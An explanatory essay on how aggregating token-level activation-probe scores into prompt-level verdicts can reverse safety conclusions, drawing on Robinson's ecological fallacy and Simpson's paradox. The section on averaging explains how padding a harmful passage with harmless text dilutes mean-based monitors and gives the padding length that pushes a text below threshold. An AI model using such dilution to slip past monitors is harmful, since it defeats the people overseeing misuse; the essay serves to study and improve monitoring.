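# How aggregating token-level signals into prompt-level safety judgments can reverse conclusions

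## Token scores, prompt verdicts and three kinds of reversal

Large language models read and write text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Companies that offer these models often run monitors that score text for danger while the model is in use. Many monitors score every token, but the company has to make decisions about a whole text, such as whether to block a prompt or have a human look at a conversation. An aggregation rule combines the token scores into one prompt-level score, which may cover a prompt alone or a prompt with its response. The usual rules take the mean of the token scores, the highest score, or the score at the final position. Each can rate a harmless text as more dangerous than a harmful one, even when nearly all the token scores are sensible.

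Models need monitoring because training them to refuse harmful requests is not yet robust enough on its own, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an espionage campaign reported in late 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly thirty organisations. The model carried out most of the operation itself. Monitors also look for problems that no user asked for. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) mentions mistakes and unauthorised actions by AI systems, which a monitor can respond to by triggering an automatic safeguard or a human review.

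Companies want a score while the model is still processing the text, because a review a week later is often too late. The volume of text rules out most ways to produce one. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) cites one Anthropic investigation of 481 million transcripts, far more than people could read. A second language model could read them, but Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the model it watches may double the cost of the service.

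### From activations to a verdict

A probe gets round the cost by reusing work that the model has already done. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations for that token. In Llama-3.3-70B, the model that McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, monitored, the list has 8,192 entries at each of 80 layers. A probe is a small classifier that reads such a list. The simplest kind is linear. If xₜ stands for the activations at token number t, the token score is

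sₜ = w·xₜ + b

where w holds one weight for each activation, w·xₜ means "multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results", and b is a constant. Training on labelled examples sets w and b so that higher scores go with danger. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on Anthropic's production monitors, then pass the score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid always rises, so it never changes which of two scores is higher.

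All this takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion to run even a small separate language model. That is why OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) can list activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, below the reviewers and investigating agents that need more compute.

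For a text of n tokens, the three common aggregation rules are:

- Mean: (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n
- Maximum: the largest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ
- Final position: sₙ

Papers differ on whether they score first or aggregate first. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes scoring every token and then averaging the scores, while the linear probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) average the activations and score the result. The order makes no difference to the mean of a linear probe, but it can change the maximum. Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), with both weights equal to 1 and b equal to 0. Each token scores 1, so the highest token score is 1. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), however, defines max pooling as taking the largest value of each activation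 separately, which gives (1, 1) and a score of 2. Below, "the maximum" always means the highest token score.

The last step compares the prompt-level score with a threshold that the operator picks in advance. The verdict is "flag" if the score is above the threshold and "pass" if it is below. A flag does not always lead to a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues tested a system on a month of real traffic, and its probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges on to a classifier that uses more compute. Together, the probe and the classifier flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

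A monitor that checks a response as the model writes it often has only an implicit aggregation rule. If the first score above the threshold stops the response, the text fails exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, which is the maximum rule. Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens first, because one token with a spuriously high activation could otherwise make a whole exchange fail.

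### A harmful text and a harmless one

Two invented texts show how much a prompt's verdict can depend on the aggregation rule. The harmful text H has 100 tokens. The dangerous passage is five consecutive tokens that score 4 each, and the other 95 tokens, including the last, score -1 each. The harmless text B also has 100 tokens. One stray token scores 4.5, and the other 99, including the last, score 0.5 each.

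The mean for H is (5 × 4 - 95 × 1) / 100 = -0.75, and for B it is (99 × 0.5 + 4.5) / 100 = 0.54. Of the other rules, only the five-token window needs arithmetic. It averages each run of five neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. This is 4 in H, where the window covers the dangerous passage, and (4.5 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 1.3 in B, where it contains the stray token and four ordinary ones.

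| Rule | H (harmful) | B (harmless) | Which ranks as more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | -0.75 | 0.54 | B |
| Maximum | 4 | 4.5 | B |
| Final position | -1 | 0.5 | B |
| Best five-token window | 4.0 | 1.3 | H |

The first three rules all rank the pair in the wrong order, each for a different reason. Under the mean, the dangerous passage adds only 0.2 to H's score, while the quiet tokens subtract 0.95. The passage would have to grow from five tokens to 31, almost a third of the text, before H scored higher than B. The maximum fails because of one token in B, without which B's highest score would be 0.5. The final-position rule fails because H's last token lies outside the dangerous passage. If H had ended with that passage, its score would have been 4 and the ranking would have been correct.

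Applying a sigmoid to the token scores before averaging still leaves H with a lower mean than B, about 0.30 against 0.63. Changing the threshold does not help either, because under any of the three rules, a threshold low enough to catch H also flags B. With the window, any threshold between 1.3 and 4.0 separates them, but the example favors the window because its length exactly matches that of the dangerous passage, which no operator knows in advance.

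Both texts have rough counterparts in practice. McKenzie and colleagues wrote difficult prompts by hand to test a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. In a case resembling B, the probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so once they removed the word "emergency". In a case resembling H, a harmful request could score lower when it followed a harmless one, as when a prompt asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street. These few hand-picked cases show that such texts exist, but not how common they are.

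### Measuring a monitor's errors

To compare monitors, researchers need to count mistakes over many texts. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it does not flag. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate and increases the miss rate, though either may stay the same. Researchers therefore often fix the false-alarm rate and report the share of harmful texts that the monitor catches. For example, Zhang and colleagues had Claude assess its own conversations, and report that Claude flagged 78% of those that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

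A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and anything below 0.5 means the monitor tends to score harmless items above harmful ones.

An AUROC can only be interpreted if we know what items it ranks. Suppose the items are the tokens of H and B, with the five tokens of the dangerous passage labelled harmful and the other 195 labelled harmless. Each harmful token scores above 194 of the 195 harmless ones, so the token-level AUROC is 194/195, or about 0.995. If the items are instead the two whole texts, the prompt-level AUROC is 0, because the harmless text scores higher than the harmful one under the mean, the maximum or the final position. Two texts are an extreme case, but they show that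 a good token-level result does not guarantee correct verdicts on prompts.

AUROC can make a monitor look better than it is, even when measured at the right level. McKenzie and colleagues tested probes for spotting "high-stakes" interactions, those that might lead to significant harm. The probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 across the test sets, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the best one caught only 43% of such cases. If a service handled a million texts, 100 of them dangerous, a monitor with those rates would catch 43 of the dangerous texts and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. McKenzie and colleagues sensibly conclude that their probes suit a first filter, backed by a better classifier, rather than a system that acts on users directly.

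The two figures differ because AUROC averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1%, where an operator may have to work, contributes at most one hundredth of the total. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, treats ordinary AUROC as unreliable for this reason and uses a logarithmic-scale version that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

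### Three kinds of reversal

The example of H and B is a verdict reversal, in which the rule scores a harmless text above a harmful one or puts a text on the wrong side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0 on the mean, H passes and B does not. This is the most immediate kind of failure for an operator, because a person with an ordinary question gets a refusal or an attacker gets an answer. Refusals of harmless requests also hurt a company, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* lists user frustration with them among the drawbacks of its first system, which had raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%.

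In a ranking reversal, monitor A beats monitor B under one aggregation rule, text length or weighting of errors but loses to it under another. The harm comes when an operator uses a benchmark to choose which monitor to buy or deploy, and the winner is the worse one for the operator's actual traffic.

Kramár and colleagues compared two probes that look for cyberattack requests in prompts to Google's Gemini, and found that prompt length reversed which one missed fewer attacks. On short attacks, a probe with learned token weights missed 9.98% and a probe that used a moving average of token scores missed 11.37%. On attacks inside very long prompts, the first missed 87.88% and the second 1.73%. But the moving-average probe also raised false alarms on 13.55% of long harmless prompts, where the other raised none, so neither would be a good monitor for long texts. Tests on short prompts alone would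 not have revealed either problem.

Changing the weighting of errors can also reverse a ranking, even when the texts stay the same. Kramár and colleagues combine false alarms and misses into one error figure. With a weight of 5 on misses, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to act as a classifier, had an error of 2.04% and the probe with learned weights had 3.53%. With a weight of 1 on misses, the language model had an error of 1.32% and the probe 0.94%. The language model made the same decisions in both comparisons, but the new weight changed which threshold suited the probe. Kramár and colleagues warn that many of their results have large error bars, so the exact gaps deserve some caution.

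A probe fitted for one aggregation rule may do badly under another, which complicates comparisons between rules. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the researchers fitted the weights w at the final token and then used them to score every token of the text. Taking the maximum token score gave a lower AUROC than using the final token's score in every case. They point out that weights fitted at the last token therefore do not transfer well to the rest of the text. The result does not show whether the maximum would have done better with weights fitted for it.

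In the third kind, a sign reversal, an association is positive at one level of analysis and negative at another, which affects how the probe is interpreted as well as how it performs. In H, higher scores go with harm, since the dangerous tokens score 4 and the rest score -1. But when H and B are compared, the harmful text, H, has the lower mean. An operator who looked only at the means might decide that the probe points the wrong way and multiply every score by -1. The means would then be in the right order, 0.75 for H and -0.54 for B, and the monitor would seem to work. But the dangerous passage would now have the lowest scores in H, and a text made up entirely of such passages would look the safest of all.

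That operator commits the ecological fallacy by inferring how single tokens behave from a pattern among whole texts. The fallacy is closely related to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend present in every group disappears or reverses in the pooled data.

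## Why within-group and between-group patterns can point in opposite directions

Social scientists ran into this problem long before token-level scoring existed. In the first half of the twentieth century, they often had figures for districts or states but not for individual residents, so they correlated the area figures and drew conclusions about people. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson checked this practice against the 1930 US census, which had both kinds of figure. Robinson called a correlation between area figures "ecological", and the sociologist Hanan Selvin introduced the term "ecological fallacy" in 1958.

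### Birthplace and illiteracy in the 1930 census

A correlation ranges from -1 to 1. It is positive if two quantities tend to rise together, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Among individual Americans aged ten or over, Robinson found a weak positive correlation of 0.118 between foreign birth and illiteracy. 9.9% of foreign-born residents were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of native-born residents. Across states, however, the correlation between the percentage born abroad and the percentage illiterate was -0.526. Across the Census Bureau's nine regional divisions, it was -0.619. Anyone who had only the area figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

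Aggregation can also exaggerate a correlation without changing its sign. Robinson also looked at race and illiteracy, and found a correlation of 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across divisions. The correlation across states is nearly four times the individual one, and the correlation across divisions is more than four times as large.

Both results have the same cause. An area correlation uses only the totals for each area, which do not show who has which characteristic. In New England, the census counted 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents in a population of 6.7 million. Those totals would be the same whether none or all of the Black residents were illiterate. The actual number was 4,000. Similarly, an operator who knows only a text's mean score and its share of harmful tokens cannot tell whether the harmful tokens got the high scores, because shuffling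 the scores among the tokens would change neither figure.

Later researchers corrected Robinson's numbers and disputed the lesson many readers drew from them. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian (2011) found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data and that the state correlation for birthplace should be -0.46 instead of -0.53, which still leaves the reversal in place. *Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) posed a more serious challenge. It modelled individuals and states together and divided residents into native-born whites, foreign-born whites and Black Americans. The associations between these groups and illiteracy became considerably weaker once the model allowed for differences between states. Population make-up could not explain those differences, and state laws segregating education had strong effects, above all on Black residents. An analysis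 of individuals that ignores where they live can therefore mislead too.

### Simpson's patients and Berkeley's applicants

In 1951 the statistician Edward Simpson described a related puzzle in which all the figures concern individuals and the only choice is whether to separate them into groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces the numbers from his example of a medical treatment. Of 40 treated patients, 20 recovered, and of 12 untreated patients, 6 recovered. Both rates are 50%, so the treatment looks useless. But it seems to help when men and women are counted separately: 8 of 13 treated men recovered (61.5%) against 4 of 7 untreated men (57.1%), and 12 of 27 treated women recovered (44.4%) against 2 of 5 untreated women (40%).

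Men recovered more often than women with or without the treatment, and they made up 7 of the 12 untreated patients but only 13 of the 40 treated ones. Each group's overall recovery rate is the average of its male and female rates, weighted by how many men and women it has. The treated group's average is therefore closer to the lower female rate, which cancels the treatment's benefit in the overall rates.

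In Simpson's example, an association disappears. In other cases, it changes sign. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) credits Cohen and Nagel with first noting a full reversal, in 1934.

The best-known real case comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* gives the totals: 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and the university accepted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Charpentier (2025), in *When Numbers Mislead Us*, gives counts for six departments:

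| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 44.5% | 30.4% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments, but a much lower rate overall. About half the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A or B, which admitted most of their applicants.

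One way to remove the effect of these choices is to give men and women the same mix of departments. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, weight each department by its total number of applicants, and find that women then come out ahead. With the counts above, the weighted rates are 43.0% for women and 38.7% for men. Nearly all of that lead comes from department A, where only 108 women applied. Without A the rates are 32.8% and 32.7%. These six departments therefore give good reason to distrust the pooled comparison, but little reason to think that the university favoured women. (The original analysis by Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, which was not limited to these six, did find a small bias in women's favour.)

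### Splitting a covariance into two parts

Both puzzles follow from one identity about covariance. Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between -1 and 1, so the two always have the same sign. For each token in a set of texts, let x be 1 if the token is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let s be its token score. Let x̄ and s̄ be the averages of x and s over all tokens. The covariance of x and s is the average of (x - x̄)(s - s̄) over all tokens. It is positive if harmful tokens score higher on average than harmless ones.

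Now let x̄ⱼ and s̄ⱼ be the averages inside text number j. Any token's distance from the overall average is its distance from its own text's average plus that text's distance from the overall average:

x - x̄ = (x - x̄ⱼ) + (x̄ⱼ - x̄)

s - s̄ = (s - s̄ⱼ) + (s̄ⱼ - s̄)

Multiplying the two right-hand sides gives four products. Two of these combine a distance inside the text with a distance between texts, such as (x - x̄ⱼ)(s̄ⱼ - s̄). Within one text, s̄ⱼ - s̄ is the same for every token, while the values of x - x̄ⱼ add up to zero, so these mixed products cancel. Averaging what remains over all tokens gives the law of total covariance:

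total covariance = average covariance inside texts + covariance between text averages

When tokens are pooled, each text counts in proportion to its length. The within-text pattern depends on how tokens differ from other tokens in the same text, and the between-text pattern depends on how whole texts differ from each other. Mathematically, the two patterns need not have the same sign.

In two more invented texts, the within-group and between-group patterns point in opposite directions. Texts P and Q have 100 tokens each, with 5 harmful tokens in P and 50 in Q.

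| | P | Q | Both texts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tokens | 5, each scoring 3 | 50, each scoring 1 | 55, averaging 1.18 |
| Harmless tokens | 95, each scoring 2 | 50, each scoring 0 | 145, averaging 1.31 |
| Mean of all tokens | 2.05 | 0.50 | 1.275 |

In both texts, P and Q, a harmful token scores exactly one point more than a harmless one. Across the pooled tokens, however, harmful tokens average 1.18 and harmless tokens average 1.31. Q also has a much lower mean score than P, even though its share of harmful tokens is ten times as large.

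When x can only be 0 or 1, the covariance within a text is the harmful share times the harmless share times the gap in score. That gives 0.05 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.0475 for P and 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 for Q, which average to 0.14875. Between texts, P's harmful share is 0.225 below the average of the two, and its mean score is 0.775 above the average. Q differs by the same amounts in the opposite directions, so the product is -0.225 × 0.775 = -0.174375 for both texts, and this is the between-text covariance. The total covariance is 0.14875 - 0.174375 = -0.025625.

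The correlation between harm and score is 1 within each text, -1 between the two texts (two points always lie on a straight line) and -0.07 over all the tokens. Robinson's formula expresses the same identity in terms of correlations, with more weight on the between-group part when more of the variation lies between groups. About 80% of the variance in the token scores of P and Q lies between the texts, because a harmless token scores 2 in one and 0 in the other.

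The formula also shows that Robinson was wrong to claim that an association is never stronger inside fairly uniform groups than in the whole population. In his birthplace figures, the between-area part is negative, so the association inside areas must be stronger than 0.118 for the overall association to be 0.118. His warning against using area correlations in place of individual ones does not depend on this claim.

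A difference between two texts can be large enough to reverse the order of their means but too small to reverse the pooled comparison of tokens. Suppose the harmless tokens in P score a and the harmful ones score a + 1, while Q stays as it is. The mean of P is then a + 0.05, which exceeds Q's mean of 0.50 when a is above 0.45. The pooled comparison does not reverse until a is above about 1.77. Between these two values, a researcher who pooled the tokens would not see the problem. With a = 1, harmful tokens average 1.09 and harmless ones 0.66, but P's mean is still about twice Q's. The same happens with the earlier pair, H and B.

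### Two fallacies and a paradox

P and Q allow three comparisons: within each text, between the texts, and across the pooled tokens. The ecological fallacy, the atomistic fallacy and Simpson's paradox each concern a different pair of these comparisons or a different direction of inference, though writers often confuse them.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a pattern among individuals from a pattern among groups. Q has more harmful tokens and a lower mean, but inferring from this that the probe gives harmful tokens lower scores would be an example of the fallacy. Concluding from Robinson's state figures that immigrants read better than natives would be another.

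*Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research* (2023), a guide for health researchers, defines the atomistic fallacy as analysing an association among individuals and then drawing conclusions about a higher level, such as organisations. In the 2004 US presidential election, for example, 62% of voters with incomes above $200,000 chose George W. Bush, compared with only 36% of those with incomes of $15,000 or less. But Bush won the fifteen poorest states, and John Kerry won most of the richest. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from the pattern among individual voters that rich states would vote for Bush.

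With monitors, the atomistic fallacy is probably the more tempting of the two. A team commits this fallacy when it tests a probe on labelled tokens, sees that harmful tokens score higher than their neighbours, and concludes that ranking texts by their mean score will put the most harmful ones on top. In P and Q, that conclusion is false even though the token-level finding is true.

Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend that holds in every group reverses in the pooled data. P and Q are an example, with a gap of +1 in each text and -0.13 in the pool. The six Berkeley departments come close but don't qualify, because men had the higher rate in two of them. The paradox is a fact about the numbers and involves no inference, so strictly it is not a fallacy. The mistake is to use the pooled figure for a question that needs the separate ones, or the other way round.

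Charpentier treats Robinson's problem as the reverse of Simpson's, which is a useful first approximation, but the two made different comparisons. Robinson compared a correlation between areas with 0.118, a pooled figure covering every individual in the country, while Simpson compared pooled figures with figures inside groups. With P and Q at a = 1, there is no Simpson's paradox because the pooled tokens agree with each text, but the ecological and atomistic fallacies would both still lead to wrong conclusions.

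An operator who has to rank whole texts needs the comparison between texts, even if the token labels are flawless. Treating token-level results as the real measure of a probe, and prompt-level results as a blurred version of them, would be an overcorrection of the kind people sometimes make when they have learned to fear the ecological fallacy. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* (2014) describes a similar belief among epidemiologists, that associations between individuals are inherently closer to the truth than those between groups.

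### What rules out a reversal

The simplest safeguard is balance, meaning that every text has the same share of harmful tokens. The shares would then not vary, so the between-text part of the covariance would be zero and the pooled association would have the same sign as the average association within texts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the matching theorem for treatments, which is that no reversal can occur if the grouping is unrelated to who gets the treatment. Simpson's table would not have been misleading if men had made up the same proportion of the treated and untreated groups. Random assignment in a large trial makes these proportions approximately equal.

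Real texts will seldom be balanced in this way, since a monitor exists to find the ones with more harm in them. But balance is easy to arrange when comparing two monitors, by having both score the same texts. Every category of text then has the same weight for both, so a monitor that catches more attacks in every category must catch more overall. If the monitors score different traffic, the overall comparison can reverse. Suppose an old monitor caught 90% of attacks in short prompts and 50% in long ones, when 90% of attacks were short. It caught 86% overall. Its replacement catches 92% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones, but attackers have moved to long prompts, which now make up half of attacks. The new monitor catches 76% overall, so it looks worse although it is better at both lengths. Running the old monitor on the new traffic would reveal this, because it would catch only 70%.

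(Balance does not protect every statistic equally. It keeps the pooled difference between two rates within the range of the differences in the groups, but the log odds ratio, a common measure in medicine, can still fall outside the range of its group values.)

A reversal is also impossible if the harmful tokens in every text average more than the harmless tokens in any text, because a pooled average always lies between the lowest and highest group averages. P and Q don't meet this condition, since harmful tokens score 1 in Q and harmless tokens score 2 in P. For a probe to meet it, harm must raise a token's score by more than the baseline differs between texts. But the condition rules out a reversal only in the pooled comparison of tokens. The mixed case with a = 0.8 meets it, since harmful tokens score at least 1 and harmless tokens at most 0.8, yet P still has the higher mean.

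Ranking texts by their mean token scores requires another condition, which the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh gave in 1978. A slope estimated from group averages equals the slope for individuals if the group average of x has no effect on an individual's outcome once we know that individual's own x. For tokens, this means that a text's share of harmful tokens must not help predict a token's score once we know whether that token is harmful.

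P and Q break Firebaugh's condition. The score of harmless tokens falls from 2 to 0 as the text's harmful share rises from 0.05 to 0.50, a slope of -2 / 0.45, or about -4.4. The slope between text means is this plus 1, the amount by which a harmful token outscores a harmless one in the same text, or about -3.4. Firebaugh's condition is stricter than necessary if an operator only wants to avoid a reversal. The harmless-token score may fall as the harmful share rises, as long as the slope is less steep than -1. If it is steeper, the mean gives lower scores to texts with more harm.

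In *Assessing Differences Between Grouped and Individual-Level Regression Coefficients*, Burstein (1978) calls Firebaugh's method the "X-rule" and finds that it predicts the gap between group and individual results slightly more accurately than a rival method. Both methods need data on individuals, so an operator who has labels only for whole texts cannot check the condition without labeling the tokens of at least a sample.

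The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal, but it questions how far that figure applies to real data that researchers can group in many ways. I would be wary of using it to estimate how often reversals occur with monitors.

Someone can also always produce a reversal on purpose. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How to win without overtly cheating)* (Percus and Percus, 2018) shows how to split a pooled comparison into two groups that both contradict it. Suppose monitor A caught 80 of 100 attacks on one service and monitor B caught 90 of 100 on another. Someone who wants A to win can look for a group in which A caught 40 of 40 and B caught 85 of 90. In the remaining group, A caught 40 of 60 and B caught 5 of 10, so A is ahead in both. Percus and Percus recommend checking whether each group's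 result is statistically significant, which would reveal that a group of ten attacks is too small to rely on. But a significance test cannot show whether the grouping makes sense. To judge that, we need to know how the data arose.

### Which comparison answers the question

Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, argues that no amount of data can determine whether to use the pooled table or the separate ones. For example, a drug can look harmful within each of two groups but helpful when the groups are pooled. If the groups are men and women, the separate tables are right, because sex may influence both who takes the drug and who recovers. If the same numbers instead describe patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment, and the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, the pooled table is right, because separating the patients hides some of the drug's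 benefit.

Pearl's rule for choosing is the back-door criterion. To measure the effect of X on Y, we should separate the data by a third variable Z if Z is not a consequence of X and if separating by Z blocks every route that links X to Y through the causes of X. Some variables that come before X create a false association when we separate by them, because they are the joint effect of two other causes, so checking that Z came before X is not enough. Pearl illustrates this with two independent coin tosses. Once we know that at least one coin landed tails, the two results are no longer independent.

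The right comparison for P and Q depends on why harmless tokens score 2 in P. Suppose P is about chemistry, and technical words raise the score of every token, harmful or not. The topic then affects both the baseline and the amount of harm, so a researcher who wants to know how harm affects the probe's score should compare tokens within each text, which gives +1. The pooled figure of -0.13 reflects which topics happened to be in the data.

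The same table could also arise because a language model's activations at one token depend on the tokens before it. Perhaps P opens with its five harmful tokens, which raise the scores of the 95 that follow, while Q's harmful half comes at the end, too late to affect the rest. P's high baseline would then be a result of the harmful tokens. Comparing tokens only with others in the same prompt would remove most of the probe's reaction to the harm, so +1 would be far too low an estimate of that reaction. A researcher could check for this effect by deleting the five tokens and scoring P again.

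Selecting texts can create a correlation that is absent from the full traffic. Suppose an operator studies only conversations that an earlier filter escalated, and the filter reacts to both harmful requests and unusual formatting. The escalated conversations without unusual formatting are mostly there because they are harmful. Harm and unusual formatting will then seem negatively correlated, even if they are unrelated in the full traffic, and a probe that responds to formatting may appear to give harmful texts low scores.

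Pearl's criterion concerns causes, whereas an operator deciding which text a reviewer should read first needs to rank texts by danger. If Q is more dangerous than P, the mean ranks them in the wrong order, whether chemistry or an early harmful passage raised P's baseline. The relevant comparison is between whole texts, scored with the rule the operator will use, in the mix of traffic the service receives. No level of aggregation is correct by default, as Buyl and De Bie say of Berkeley.

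Knowing the cause can still help the operator find a remedy. If topic raises the baseline, and the operator can identify the topic before reaching a verdict, it can compare chemistry texts only with each other and set a separate threshold for them. Subtracting each text's own mean from its token scores would be a mistake. It removes the difference in baseline, but it also gives every text a mean of zero, so the mean can no longer rank them. Using the maximum instead doesn't correct the ranking here, because after the subtraction the highest score is 0.95 in P and 0.50 in Q.

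## Averaging over tokens

The mean gives every token equal weight, so three numbers determine it completely: the share of tokens that are harmful, the average score of those tokens, and the average score of the rest. Suppose a text has n tokens, m of them harmful. If the harmful tokens average h and the others average k, the scores add up to m × h + (n - m) × k. Dividing by n, and writing p for the harmful share m/n, gives

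mean = p × h + (1 - p) × k

The formula is often more useful in another form:

mean = k + p × (h - k)

A text without harmful tokens has a mean of k, its baseline. Harmful tokens raise the mean above the baseline by their share of the text times the gap between harmful and harmless token scores. In H, the harmful text with five tokens at 4 and 95 at -1, the gap is 5 points, but harmful tokens make up only 5% of the text, so they raise the mean by only 0.25.

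### How much padding hides a harmful passage

Suppose an attacker leaves the harmful passage alone and adds harmless text around it. The lift is m × (h - k) / n, so it halves each time the text doubles in length. If the threshold t lies between k and h, the mean stays above it only while

n < m × (h - k) / (t - k)

With the scores in H and a threshold of 0, the limit is 5 × 5 / 1 = 25 tokens. The monitor flags the text at 24 tokens, where the mean is about 0.04, but passes it at 25, where the mean is exactly 0. More than a fifth of the tokens must be harmful for the monitor to flag the text, which means more than 180,000 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. This dilution is severe in practice. A probe that Kramár and colleagues tested with the mean rule missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones.

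Lowering the threshold for longer texts is of limited help. Suppose harmless token scores vary independently around k with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of n such tokens then has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which shrinks as the text grows, but the lift shrinks faster. At 100 tokens, H's lift of 0.25 is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the mean. At 10,000 tokens, the lift of 0.0025 is only 0.25 times the standard deviation, so no threshold can reliably detect the passage. Real texts are even harder to classify because baseline scores also differ between topics, and those differences don't average out as a text grows.

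The formula assumes that padding doesn't change the passage's own scores. In most language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so padding can change the passage's scores if it comes before the passage but not if it comes after.

Some evidence suggests that models detect harmful content less accurately in long inputs even without averaging. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three open models numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the hateful, offensive or toxic ones. When they added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences, and a smaller share of the sentences they picked were harmful. The total number picked stayed close to the true number, so the models estimated the amount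 of harmful content better than they located it. The sentences were random and did not form a continuous text, and a model's activations may hold information that its answers do not. Still, replacing the mean with another rule may not solve the problem with long texts.

### Baseline and share

Dilution concerns one passage in texts of different lengths. When two different texts are compared, their baselines matter as well, and the formula separates the two effects. In the texts P and Q from the previous section, harmful tokens score one point more than harmless ones. P has a baseline of 2 and a harmful share of 0.05, while Q has a baseline of 0 and a share of 0.50. The difference between their means, Q minus P, is therefore

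- Baseline: 0 - 2 = -2.00
- Share: (0.50 - 0.05) × 1 = +0.45

These add up to -1.55, the gap between Q's mean of 0.50 and P's mean of 2.05. The share part has the right sign, since Q contains more harm, but the baseline part has the opposite sign and is more than four times as large.

Adding more harmful tokens to Q could not raise its mean to P's. Harmful tokens score one point higher than harmless ones, so increasing their share can raise a text's mean by at most one point. If all of Q's tokens were like its harmful ones, its mean would be 1, still less than half of P's.

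If the score gap between harmful and harmless tokens also differs between texts, the split needs a third part. The share part becomes the difference in shares times the average gap, and the new gap part is the difference in gaps times the average share. For example, if Q's harmful tokens scored 3 instead of 1, its mean would be 1.50. The difference from P would be -0.55, made up of -2.00 from the baseline, +0.90 from the share and +0.55 from the gap. Q would still rank below P, even though its harmful tokens would score as high as P's and be ten times as common.

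An operator with token labels for a sample of texts can calculate these parts to see which problem to address. If the baseline part dominates, separate thresholds for different kinds of text may help. If the baselines are similar and harmful texts score low because their harmful passages are short, separate thresholds will help little, and the operator needs a rule that gives those passages more weight.

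### Averaging logits or averaging probabilities

"The mean" can refer to two different calculations, because a monitor can average its raw token scores, called logits, or the probabilities that the sigmoid turns them into. The sigmoid preserves the order of single scores, but not always the order of averages. Here are three invented texts of three tokens each:

| Token logits | Mean logit | Mean probability |
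|---|---|---|
| 10, -2, -2 | 2 | 0.41 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| -10, 2, 2 | -2 | 0.59 |

The first text has a higher mean logit than the second but a lower mean probability. A logit of 10 can outweigh several negative logits, but it converts to a probability just under 1, barely higher than a logit of 4 does. The choice of average can also change whether the monitor flags a text. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so these are natural thresholds for the two averages. With these thresholds, the monitor flags the first text on mean logit but not on mean probability. It flags the third only on mean probability, because one very low logit outweighs two moderately high ones in the mean logit.

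Kramár and colleagues average logits and apply the sigmoid to the result. This can reduce or worsen dilution, depending on how the harmless tokens score. With H's scores, harmful tokens must make up more than 20% of the prompt to flag it when averaging logits, and more than about 32% when averaging probabilities, so averaging logits works better. If the harmless tokens scored -10 instead of -1, the required shares would be about 71% and 51%, and averaging probabilities would work better. Averaging logits therefore makes dilution easier when a probe gives harmless tokens very negative scores.

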